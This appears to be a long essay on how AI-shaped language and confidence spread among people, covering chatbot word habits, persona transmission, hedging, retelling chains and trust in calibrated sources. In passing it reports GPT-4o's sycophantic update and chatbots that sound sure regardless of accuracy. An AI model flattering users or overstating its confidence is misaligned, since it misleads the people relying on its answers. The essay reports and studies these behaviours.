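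### AI-favoured words in human speech

Some words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies", have become more common in human speech. Writing is poor evidence that people have picked up these words, because a model may have produced the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

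The same paper describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which such words became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable items that had moved in step with the one of interest before it. The comparison suggested that ChatGPT caused the increase. However, some speakers may have been reading scripts drafted by a chatbot rather than using the words in their own speech.

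*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoided that problem by analysing unscripted podcast conversation. Most AI-associated words became moderately more common there, but the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant. The study did not estimate what would have happened without AI. Its researchers point out that the words may already have been spreading, in which case models only sped up the change.

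*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which Yakura and colleagues found that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them. The experiment shows, as recordings cannot, that the habit can pass from a model to a person, but it was too short to show how long the habit lasts.

None of these words is alarming, funny or moving, so the content biases described earlier do not predict their success. Conformity might, because people judge how common a word is by how often they meet it, and a single model can repeat the words it overuses in millions of conversations, which makes them seem more popular than they are. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* traces the overuse to training on human feedback. If both explanations are right, raters' preferences led the model to overuse the words, and repetition then spread them to speakers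 who may never have noticed them.

### Copying whoever scores best

People can also choose what to copy by its results. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, participants made ten moves through a network of links that each added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people disliked, to reach links worth 400 points each. Without machines to learn from, only one of 600 participants discovered this strategy. A program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

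In the later generations, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. About 87 per cent chose the highest scorer. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people used the strategy in every generation, and in the other six it died out. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants in the populations with machines could also explain the strategy in their own words, so many understood it and were not just imitating moves.

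This is a context bias, because learners chose whom to copy by looking at each player's record. Such a bias can spread a strategy very quickly. Suppose one of eight players uses the better strategy and each learner sees five of the eight. A learner then has a 62.5 per cent chance of seeing that player. If 87 per cent of learners copy the highest-scoring player they see, about 54 per cent of the next generation will try the strategy. By comparison, the combined advantage of 1.331 calculated earlier for alarming answers would raise a variant's share from 12.5 per cent to only about 16 per cent.

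Copying by results also preserves different habits from those a content bias preserves. Under a content bias, people keep what they notice, enjoy or remember, whether or not it works. When they copy by results, they can keep a dull or unpleasant method, such as a tedious way of checking AI-written code that catches more errors, and they drop exciting methods that fail. But they must be able to see the results and connect them with the method. The experiment displayed exact scores, whereas a spiral persona or the word "delve" has no score, and most chatbot users never learn how well another person's way of using the chatbot has worked.

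Popularity is the most visible measure of success on social media. When attention is the reward, as it is for the mass-producers of AI videos, copying what succeeds can favour the same alarming, funny or touching material as a content bias does.

### Telling transmission from independent origin

To show that a persona spreads from person to person, researchers would first need to know how often it appears without any contact. Let a be the share of conversations that produce the persona when the user has never met it, and b the share when the user has seen a seed or another user's posts. With C₀ conversations of the first kind and C₁ of the second, the expected number of cases is

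cases = a·C₀ + b·C₁

Transmission requires b to be clearly larger than a. A fairer test would assign prompts at random rather than compare existing users, because people who visit forums about awakened chatbots may already talk to their own chatbots about mysticism. Some new conversations would begin with a seed, others with an equally mystical text that describes no persona, and others with an ordinary question. If only the seeds produced spiral personas, they would be transmitting something specific. The test would need to use GPT-4o, or a model with similar habits, because the value of a can differ greatly between models.

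That experiment would show that people can transmit the persona, but not how many of the known cases began that way. To estimate that, researchers could look for arbitrary details that cases share, much as scholars trace manuscripts through shared copying errors. A detail is stronger evidence of copying the more common it is in copies than in independent cases. If every copy mentions resonance but 29 per cent of independent cases do too, finding it multiplies the odds of copying over independent origin by only about 3.4 (1 / 0.29). Spirals are also weak evidence if models readily produce them unprompted. An invented name that a model would produce once in 10,000 conversations could multiply the odds by up to 10,000.

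Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is easier to trace because its original instructions leaked. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 stories from 12 models, which received either those instructions, the single line "You are Sydney" or no instructions. The single line doesn't describe Sydney's character, so if it brings out traits of the original that are missing without instructions, the models most likely learned them from text about Sydney in their training data. In that case, the persona could spread without users copying a full description.

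If people are spreading a persona, it should continue on other models after the original disappears, and it should keep reaching new users after its first promoters stop posting. Moltbook's forum invitation did not keep reaching new users after its first promoters stopped. The evidence on whether spiral personas outlast their original model is mixed, since Lopez saw a decline after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o but also some new cases.

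Complete, dated conversations would be the most direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined private logs in which some users came to believe that a chatbot was sentient or developed rituals with it. Logs like these could show whether a user pasted in a seed prompt before the persona first appeared, but not what the user had read on Reddit beforehand, so researchers would also have to ask users for their browsing history.

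## Whether hedged AI answers lose to confident ones

Hedges can disappear because readers choose to share a confident answer instead of a hedged one, or because they leave out the hedge when they repeat an answer. Suppose one chatbot writes that a mushroom is "probably edible" and another writes that it is edible. Readers might repost only the second answer, or they might tell a friend about the first and forget the word "probably".

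Research on choice has measured several things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how far people believe an answer or its source, preference is which of two sources they would pick, and reliance is acting on an answer without checking it. Sharing differs from all three, because someone may fully trust an answer about drug doses and have no reason to post it, or may post an answer because it is ridiculous.

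### Why confident advisers seem better informed

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

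Price and Stone explain this with the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In two of the experiments, the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. In one of these, it also influenced how many correct judgments the students thought each adviser had made. Both impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred.

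In a made-up example, two advisers each predict the direction of 100 stocks, and each gets 70 right. The first always claims to be 70 per cent sure, and the second always claims to be 95 per cent sure. A client who uses the confidence heuristic would think the second adviser's forecasts are better, but they are worse under the Brier score described earlier, with an average penalty of 0.27 compared with 0.21 for the first adviser's.

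The shortcut often works in daily life, because people who know the way to the station usually sound surer than people who are guessing. It misleads when a source sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The studies covered financial advice, product performance and sports results, which are hard to predict, so a forecaster who claims near-certainty may seem not to understand the subject. Advisers could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more between predictions. A calibrated chatbot would vary its confidence in the same way.

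However, Price and Stone found that students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, were somewhat more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying hard thinking may be a different trait from questioning first impressions, which would reconcile this finding with the earlier one.

### A confidence label under a chatbot's answer

All those advisers were presented as people. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on AI answers. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. About 4,100 of them also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, the figure 85% or 30%, or a sentence claiming that plant experts agreed. The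 researchers added both high- and low-confidence signs to correct and incorrect answers, so the signs did not indicate which answers were correct.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence sign averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence sign averaged 3.62. This effect is small. If we picked one person from each group at random and ignored ties, the person who saw the high-confidence sign would have given the higher rating about 55 per cent of the time.

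But being right made no more difference than looking confident. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, even though the incorrect answer to the drug question gave a starting dose five times too high. The two effects were independent, so participants would have rated a wrong answer with a high-confidence sign about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one. When readers can't judge the content, even a weak cue can affect their ratings as much as correctness does.

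The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Participants' trust, also rated from 1 to 5, rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence sign and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But part of the difference may be because trust started higher for confident answers and so had further to fall.

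In ordinary use, people are not shown the right answer afterwards. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, of whom 94.7 per cent said they sometimes, but not always, checked chatbot answers. When asked why they checked, just over half (52.2 per cent) chose wanting to be accurate before sharing the information with others.

Finding an error doesn't always damage trust either. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49 per cent said such answers had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Some of that loss happened during the survey, when an example of a false answer alarmed people who had not known about the problem. A chatbot that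 always sounds sure may therefore keep many users even after they catch it in a mistake.

### What people do with a hedged answer

People can rate an answer's accuracy without having to act on it, so ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave everyone 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. The questions were hard geography trivia, such as the capital of Kiribati, and participants saw only the opening of the AI's answer, for example "I think it's…".

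People relied less on an answer when the AI expressed doubt. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65 per cent of the time. Rathi and colleagues estimated how often this would mislead people by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o.

| Language | Strongly worded answers people relied on | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
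|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is a rough guide. The reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, so no participant saw those wrong answers. The word "overrely" is also debatable for GPT-4o in English. The model was right 89 per cent of the time when it sounded certain, so relying on two-thirds of such answers is not reckless. The warning about overreliance is more convincing for the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, which was wrong in 38 per cent of its strongly worded English answers and 70 per cent of its Japanese ones.

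The Japanese results show how a hedge can lose its effect. Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", and GPT-4o did the same, hedging heavily in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not protect them. If chatbots attached "it's possible that" to every English sentence, English speakers might learn to ignore it too. This extrapolates from one language to another, since the study did not track anyone's habits over time.

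Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain answers, which express no level of confidence, than on answers that express certainty. The usual alternative to a hedged answer such as "it may be Tarawa" is the plain "The capital is Tarawa", and rarely "I am 100 per cent sure it is Tarawa". The plain answer sounds like common knowledge and gives readers no reason to think about confidence.

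The form of the hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each reasoning step also did less of their own checking, such as web searches. None of the displays reliably helped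 people answer correctly.

So expressing uncertainty doesn't always make users less likely to agree with a model. One explanation is that when the doubtful words are red, readers assume the unmarked ones are safe. However, Villavicencio and colleagues calculated uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the level of detail wasn't the only difference between the displays.

Rathi and colleagues cite a study by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust among people making decisions with a model's help. If that result is general, trust peaks at moderate confidence, perhaps because a little doubt seems honest but a lot makes the answer useless. This would fit the reflective thinkers' preference for moderately confident advisers. An experiment comparing only very hedged answers with very confident ones could then miss the answers people trust most.

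### Hedges that carry little information

None of these comparisons tests calibration directly, because a hedge shows only that a model sounds unsure. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how closely hedges track accuracy. They paid people to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to predict these ratings. This let them compare how sure a model sounded with how often it was right.

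On a set of difficult factual questions, the average gap for GPT-5 mini was 48 percentage points, and it fell to 34 when the researchers told the model to hedge if it was unsure. On an easier set, the instruction reduced the gap from 25 points to 21. Even with the instruction, the model's wording remained a poor guide to its accuracy. These figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

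Readers who ignored such hedges would miss little. Experiments in which people favour a confident answer are therefore harder to interpret, since people may have learned that a chatbot's "may" and "might" carry little information. They might respond differently to a model that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, but they would have to check many of its answers to notice.

### Trusting an answer and passing it on

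None of the experiments above on AI confidence measured whether people share the AI's answers. Warren and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to recommend the chatbot, but only after revealing whether its answer was right. Recommending a chatbot is also different from sharing one of its answers.

The closest evidence comes from the sweetener texts in the study by Ghafouri and Ferrara. Readers were about as willing to share the original hedged text as the original assertive one, and they found the hedged text's author slightly more credible. But the two texts took different positions on sweeteners, and both were so extreme that they may have put readers off for opposite reasons. The result counts against the idea that more confidence always helps, but it doesn't show how an ordinary "probably" would compare with a plain statement.

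Blaine and Boyer's participants kept warnings about dangers that were only 2 per cent likely, which hints that expressed doubt need not stop people from passing on a warning. But a low probability is not quite a hedge, because a writer can be very sure that a risk is small.

Social media data could add to this, but the field results on AI-made posts described earlier compare posts by features such as tone, topic and length, not by how certain they sound. A correlation between confident language and engagement would also be hard to interpret, for the same reasons as the correlation between moral-emotional words and retweets. A confident claim that turns out to be false may also draw hundreds of comments correcting it, which would count as engagement.

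None of these studies made the most important comparison, which is whether people more often share a calibrated AI answer or an overconfident one when both are equally accurate. The confidence heuristic gives some reason to expect the overconfident answer to be shared more, because an answer that seems better informed may make the person who posts it look better informed too. But people who expect someone to check their posts may prefer a hedged answer, since sharing a confident error could embarrass them. Measures of trust don't show which motive is stronger.

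### What happens to caveats when people retell

People who paraphrase an answer can lose its caveats without preferring the bolder version. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes a case from 2006, when a large trial found that a diet lower in fat and higher in fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. Successive press releases and news stories overlooked the trial's methodological caveats and the benefits it had found, and news reports came to claim overwhelmingly that food had little to do with health.

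Such cases don't show whether retelling or lack of space did the damage. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues separated the two using 16 summaries of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long. In one procedure, a worker shortened the summary to about 1,000 characters, another shortened that version to 500, and so on down to 64. In the other, workers shortened the original directly to each length. Comparing texts of the same length shows how much damage comes from passing the message through several people.

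The conclusion, the part readers most need, lost more accuracy than any other kind of information. For a given length, texts that had passed through a chain stated it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than those made directly from the original. Forgetting can't explain this, because workers had the text in front of them as they wrote. One conclusion was that coffee drinking was associated with lower mortality in non-smokers. A worker could distort it by leaving out the non-smokers or by claiming that coffee makes people live longer. Texts that kept more of the original wording were less distorted, and a good intermediate summary sometimes helped later workers by removing unimportant details.

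Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed among experts. The first person in each of 15 chains read six media articles about triclosan and then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and only 3 reached the end, all 3 of them distorted.

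Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. By the tenth person, about 11 per cent of the original number of reassuring statements remained, compared with about 24 per cent of the alarming ones, according to curves the researchers fitted to their data. In a message about a possible danger, a reassurance is often a caveat. For example, someone who hears only that triclosan may be harmful misses the caveat that its use is well controlled.

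The speakers' own views partly explain this. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassurances and emphasise harms, while those who were less worried tended to do the reverse. Messages generally became more alarming as they passed along the chains, but some individuals made them less so. A caveat may therefore survive if it fits the views of the person passing it on.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether people can repair a distorted message by going back to the source. The 154 participants passed written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Averaged over the whole chain, 74 per cent of the positive and negative statements in the nuclear messages were negative, compared with 65 per cent in the food additive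 messages. Only the nuclear chains became clearly more negative as they went on.

At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person saw only the previous message, while another also saw the original articles. People who saw the articles distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent for those who did not. But even with the articles, messages in the nuclear chains remained more negative than those at the start. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a partial return to balance. It still suggests that linking to the full chatbot answer may correct the facts in a retelling more easily than its emphasis.

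In the largest experiments of this kind, by Melumad, Meyer and Kim, news summaries lost facts and gained opinions as people retold them. Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News* reports ten experiments with 11,000 participants, and quotes Melumad as finding the effect "really hard to turn off". Retellers added the opinions to win their listeners over. These opinions make hedges harder to count, because "I think this is dangerous" is worded like a hedge but expresses a conviction. A retelling could lose every caveat in the original and still contain more phrases like "I think" than the original did.

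People can also settle an uncertainty in their own favour. Pacific Standard's *The Ugliest Game of Telephone* describes research in which an ambiguous event became, within a few tellings, a clear case of the teller's side being wronged. If a chatbot writes that a council may have broken its rules, the council's opponents might tell people that it did, while its supporters might report that the chatbot found no clear violation.

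Together these studies make it likely that people drop caveats when they retell information. However, they measured related things, such as correct conclusions, reassuring statements and opinions. None counted how often people kept "may" or "probably" when passing information on, as Ghafouri and Ferrara did for hedges in AI relays.

### An invented example

Choice and change can both produce a world full of confident answers, and an example with invented figures shows how quickly. A chatbot's answer has a hedged and a confident version, which start with the same number of shares. Each share reaches 20 new people, and 6 per cent of those who see the confident version share it, compared with 5 per cent for the hedged version.

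Each share of the confident version then leads to 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 more. The hedged version neither grows nor shrinks, because each share leads to 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 more. After ten rounds the number of confident shares has multiplied by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the confident version makes up 6.2 / (6.2 + 1), or about 86 per cent, of the shares in that round.

That percentage depends only on the ratio between the two growth factors. If each share reached 16 people instead of 20, the factors would be 0.96 and 0.80, and both versions would die out. The confident version would still make up 86 per cent of the few shares left in the tenth round. So even if most answers in circulation were confident, that would not mean that confidence makes an answer go viral.

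Suppose instead that people pass on both versions equally often, but in their own words. Each retelling keeps a hedge with probability 0.8, and nobody adds one. After five retellings, about a third of the hedged answers (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) still have their hedge.

| Rounds | Confident share if people prefer to share that version | Confident share if retellers sometimes drop the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
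| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 84% |
| 10 | 86% | 95% |

With these figures, careless retelling removes hedged answers faster than the preference for sharing confident ones does. The loss rate is plausible, since a piece of information in the triclosan chains had about a 20 per cent chance of disappearing at each step after the first two. Jagiello and Hills found higher rates of 35 to 37 per cent in written messages, which would leave only about a tenth of the hedges after five retellings. But those rates describe whole statements, and a single word such as "probably" may be easier to lose, or easier to keep because it is short.

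The result also changes if some retellers add doubt. If one plain version in 20 gains a hedge at each retelling, the hedged share stops falling at 20 per cent, because at that point people add hedges as fast as they drop them (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20 × 0.20). A small group of careful retellers can therefore keep caution from disappearing, although it still becomes uncommon.

Hedged answers could lose out because people prefer confident ones or because hedges get dropped in retelling, and these two processes call for different remedies. A screenshot keeps every hedge, so hedged answers shared that way can lose out only if people prefer confident ones. When people describe an answer from memory, a hedge built into the main claim may last longer than a separate warning at the end, although that also needs testing.

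The example's difference in sharing, between 6 and 5 per cent, would be hard to detect. Researchers would have to show each version to about 8,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. An experiment the size of Warren and colleagues', with 5,151 participants divided between two versions, would have only about a one in three chance. Most of the other experiments described here had a few hundred participants at most, so even if they had measured sharing and found no difference, people could still have preferred confident answers strongly enough to fill a feed with them.

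## When calibrated content can hold its own

People's preference for confident answers depends partly on what they know about the source's accuracy. In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a source without learning whether it was right. In ordinary life, people sometimes discover a source's errors, and a confident source can then lose more credibility than a cautious one.

### Confidence after a mistake

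In two experiments reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), errors in testimony damaged confident witnesses' credibility more than that of unconfident ones. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people judging two witnesses to a car accident at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

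MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments with opposing witnesses and concluded that people rely on confidence when they have no better information. Once people could see a witness's calibration, meaning how well the witness's confidence matched the facts, they judged the witness by it. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that the answer depends on how people show their confidence. Participants chose one of two candidates as a partner for a task, such as guessing emotions from photographs of faces, with a prize draw. Some participants read what the candidates had said about a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one expected a below-average score. Other participants only watched or met the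 candidates, who talked about topics such as where they came from. The confident candidate had an open posture and a firm voice, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had done equally badly, or in one experiment that both had scored average, and chose again.

| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | After seeing scores |
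|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing emotions, male candidates | In words | 68% | 40% |
| | By manner | 69% | 67% |
| Guessing emotions, female candidates | In words | 69% | 38% |
| | By manner | 71% | 66% |
| Guessing ages | In words | 59% | 36% |
| | By manner | 69% | 66% |
| Guessing emotions, average scores | In words | 60% | 37% |
| | By manner, in person | 66% | 65% |

Confidence expressed in words backfired every time, but a confident manner kept almost all of its appeal. Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. A test score can disprove a boast about it, whereas a firm voice doesn't commit the speaker to any specific claim. In another experiment, both candidates said afterwards that they had never been confident about the task. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the confident candidate's believability at 3.63 if he had only acted confident, and at 2.33 if he had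 said he was confident.

To test the explanation, Tenney and colleagues showed everyone the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one briskly and one hesitantly. They told half the participants that the men were doing the emotion task and the other half that they were rating products. Among those who thought the brisk man was confident about the task itself, the share choosing him fell from 83 to 47 per cent once they saw his score. Among the others, it fell only from 77 to 63 per cent. A confident manner therefore stops protecting someone when people can tie it to a particular failure, although even then the two men were about equally popular.

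These results don't show that caution itself won people over. In most of the experiments, the cautious candidate had correctly predicted a poor score, so participants may have been rewarding his accuracy. The experiment with average scores separates caution from accuracy a little, because there the cautious candidate had been too pessimistic, and 63 per cent of those who had read the candidates' statements still chose him. But his prediction was still closer than that of his rival, who had claimed to be far above average.

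A chatbot can suggest competence through a fluent, expert tone and a tidy layout, much as a person can through posture, without stating how sure it is. If this comparison holds, a model that says it is "95 per cent sure" risks losing more trust when it is wrong than one that only sounds authoritative. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with AI answers, however, people lost trust mainly because of the error, and a sign of high confidence added only a small further loss.

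Judging a source by its calibration also takes mental effort. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated sources, but children aged five and six did not. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time also made less use of calibration. People scrolling through a feed may be similarly distracted, even when the information they need to judge a source is on the screen.

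### What posters lose by sharing falsehoods

People who repost an error can lose standing too. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, showed 1,040 Americans three or four news stories from a made-up outlet or acquaintance, then measured trust in the source on a scale from 1 to 7. A fake story after three real ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while a real story after three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. A fake story that helped the reader's own political side still lowered trust by 0.95.

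Altay and colleagues also asked people how much money they would want for sharing fake stories. On average, about two-thirds asked for at least $10 per story, even when it favoured their own party. They wanted more to share a story under their own name than to have an anonymous account post it. This is better evidence that reputation matters than Acerbi's comparison of anonymous posting with posting to friends, where people chose nearly the same stories either way.

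But the last experiment, which used news about COVID-19, shows that much of this reluctance has other causes. About 71 per cent of people wanted payment to share a fake story, and 56.5 per cent wanted it even for a real one. Falsehood accounted for the difference of about 15 points, and the rest was presumably the general unwillingness to post that Acerbi also observed. In the earlier payment experiment, however, 9 per cent of those asked about their own accounts would have shared every fake story for free, and they supplied 37 per cent of all the free shares. All of these were stated intentions, so the real proportions could differ.

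A reputation for accuracy also protects only against errors that the audience recognises. Altay and colleagues chose fake stories that people in a pre-test had found much less accurate than the real ones, but Warren and colleagues' participants rated wrong chatbot answers almost as accurate as right ones. A person who reposts a chatbot's wrong drug dose may therefore never lose credibility for it. Altay and colleagues also did not test whether adding "probably" reduces the damage to a sharer's reputation when a claim turns out to be false, though the witness experiments suggest that it would.

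### How many errors would have to come to light

The earlier example with invented figures gives a way to estimate how much exposure a hedged answer needs. Each share of the confident version led to 1.2 more, and each share of the hedged version led to 1.0. If a fraction e of the confident posts is exposed as wrong in every round and stops spreading, the two versions grow equally fast when

1.2 × (1 − e) = 1.0

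This gives e = 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 per cent. If exposure also stops 5 per cent of the hedged posts in each round, the right-hand side becomes 0.95 and the break-even point rises to about 21 per cent. If exposure stops both kinds of post at the same rate, the confident version keeps its full advantage.

The larger problem is that e can't stay constant, because only false posts can be exposed as false. Suppose 30 per cent of the confident posts are false and fact-checkers stop 56 per cent of those in each round. The first round removes about 17 per cent of the confident posts, which is the break-even amount. By the fifth round nearly all the false ones have gone, while the true ones have kept spreading at 1.2. Confident posts then make up 64 per cent of all posts, compared with 71 per cent without fact-checking.

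So exposing errors favours accuracy much more than it favours calibration. A post may be true and still claim far more certainty than the evidence allowed, and this overconfidence shows only in the source's longer record. The calculation assumes that followers don't remember that record. If they leave an account after its third confident mistake, fewer people see its later posts, including the true ones, and hedged posts gain more than calculated. The calculation also assumes that everyone learns of an error immediately, but many people never see a correction, and an argument over a false post may bring it new readers.

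### Prompts, notes and agreement across sides

Platforms can try to make people think about accuracy before they share by showing an accuracy prompt, which is a short reminder or a question such as whether a headline is true. The idea rests on a gap that Altay and colleagues describe between people's ability to tell real news from fake and their willingness to act on it. People sometimes share stories they could have recognised as false, and a reminder might stop them.

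A prompt to think about accuracy favours accurate answers when people know something about the subject. But readers often can't tell which chatbot answers are wrong, and the prompt could then lead them to share whichever answer sounds surer, even if another is better calibrated.

Community Notes supplies the missing information by attaching a correction to the post. A note addresses whether the post is misleading, while an AI label shows only how the post was made. X shows a note publicly only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. A note can also restore a caveat the poster left out, so it can help calibration as well as accuracy.

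Its main weakness is delay, since somebody has to notice the post, write a note and wait for enough ratings. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the post stops spreading. In an invented example, a post collects half of its remaining reposts every five hours, and a note halves the reposts still to come. A note that appears after five hours prevents 25 per cent of the total reposts. After 15 hours, seven-eighths of the reposts have already happened, so the same note prevents only about 6 per cent. Many posts never get a note, including most of those that people asked Grok about, though some of these may have needed no correction.

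A platform could apply the same rule of agreement across political sides to ordinary posts. Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 10 per cent of the other approve of one post, while 40 per cent of each side approve of another. Ranking by average approval puts the divisive post first, at 45 per cent against 40. Ranking by approval from the less enthusiastic side puts it far below the other post, at 10 per cent against 40. This second ranking takes away much of the reward for attacking opponents, which is a major reason for posting according to the goals view.

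However, a claim that both parties agree on isn't necessarily true. A well-supported finding that embarrasses one party could easily get the 80 and 10 per cent, while a remark that the issue is complicated and both sides have a point gets the 40 and 40. A calibrated source has to state the embarrassing finding plainly when the evidence is strong. Of the changes considered here, ranking by agreement is the most likely to reward blandness. It also helps little with claims about snake plants or drug doses, because people don't divide by party on them.

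In 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, with people still deciding which ones appear. A program can draft a note within minutes of a post and can cover posts that volunteers would ignore, but the note must still wait for ratings. If the developer trains the program on which notes raters approve, it learns from people's reactions, as GPT-4o did from the thumbs-up button before its sycophantic update. Because the raters come from opposing sides, the program may learn to write mildly. A confident error in a note is a more serious danger, because readers would take it for a correction. Human raters are the safeguard, but they too may struggle to judge fluent, plausible text.

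### Uncertainty that costs little trust

These measures all act after an answer is written, but writers and developers can also choose a form of uncertainty that readers don't hold against them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared several forms in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

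Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The sentence lowered both more, by 0.55 for the number and 0.21 for the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range looks precise, so readers are less likely to take it as a sign of incompetence. In one experiment, other numerical forms did less well, as both a range without a central figure and a figure followed by "plus or minus" lowered trust in the number.

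They also tested the idea on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered a short survey. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In the online experiments, people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures.

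Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and one version added a range from 10 to 34 per cent. Even this wide range only slightly lowered trust in the number and did not lower trust in the source. The results for predictions are less settled. Kerr and colleagues also found little loss of trust for predictions, but they cite another study in which giving future COVID-19 deaths as a range reduced people's general trust in scientists.

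These findings are less encouraging for calibration than for caution, for two reasons. First, single words such as "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust, but they also didn't make readers think the number was more uncertain. A chatbot that often uses such words could therefore look careful to its developer without conveying any uncertainty to its users. Second, doubling or halving the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. If people respond to the presence of a range but ignore its width, they will trust a source that works out honest ranges no more than one that makes them up.

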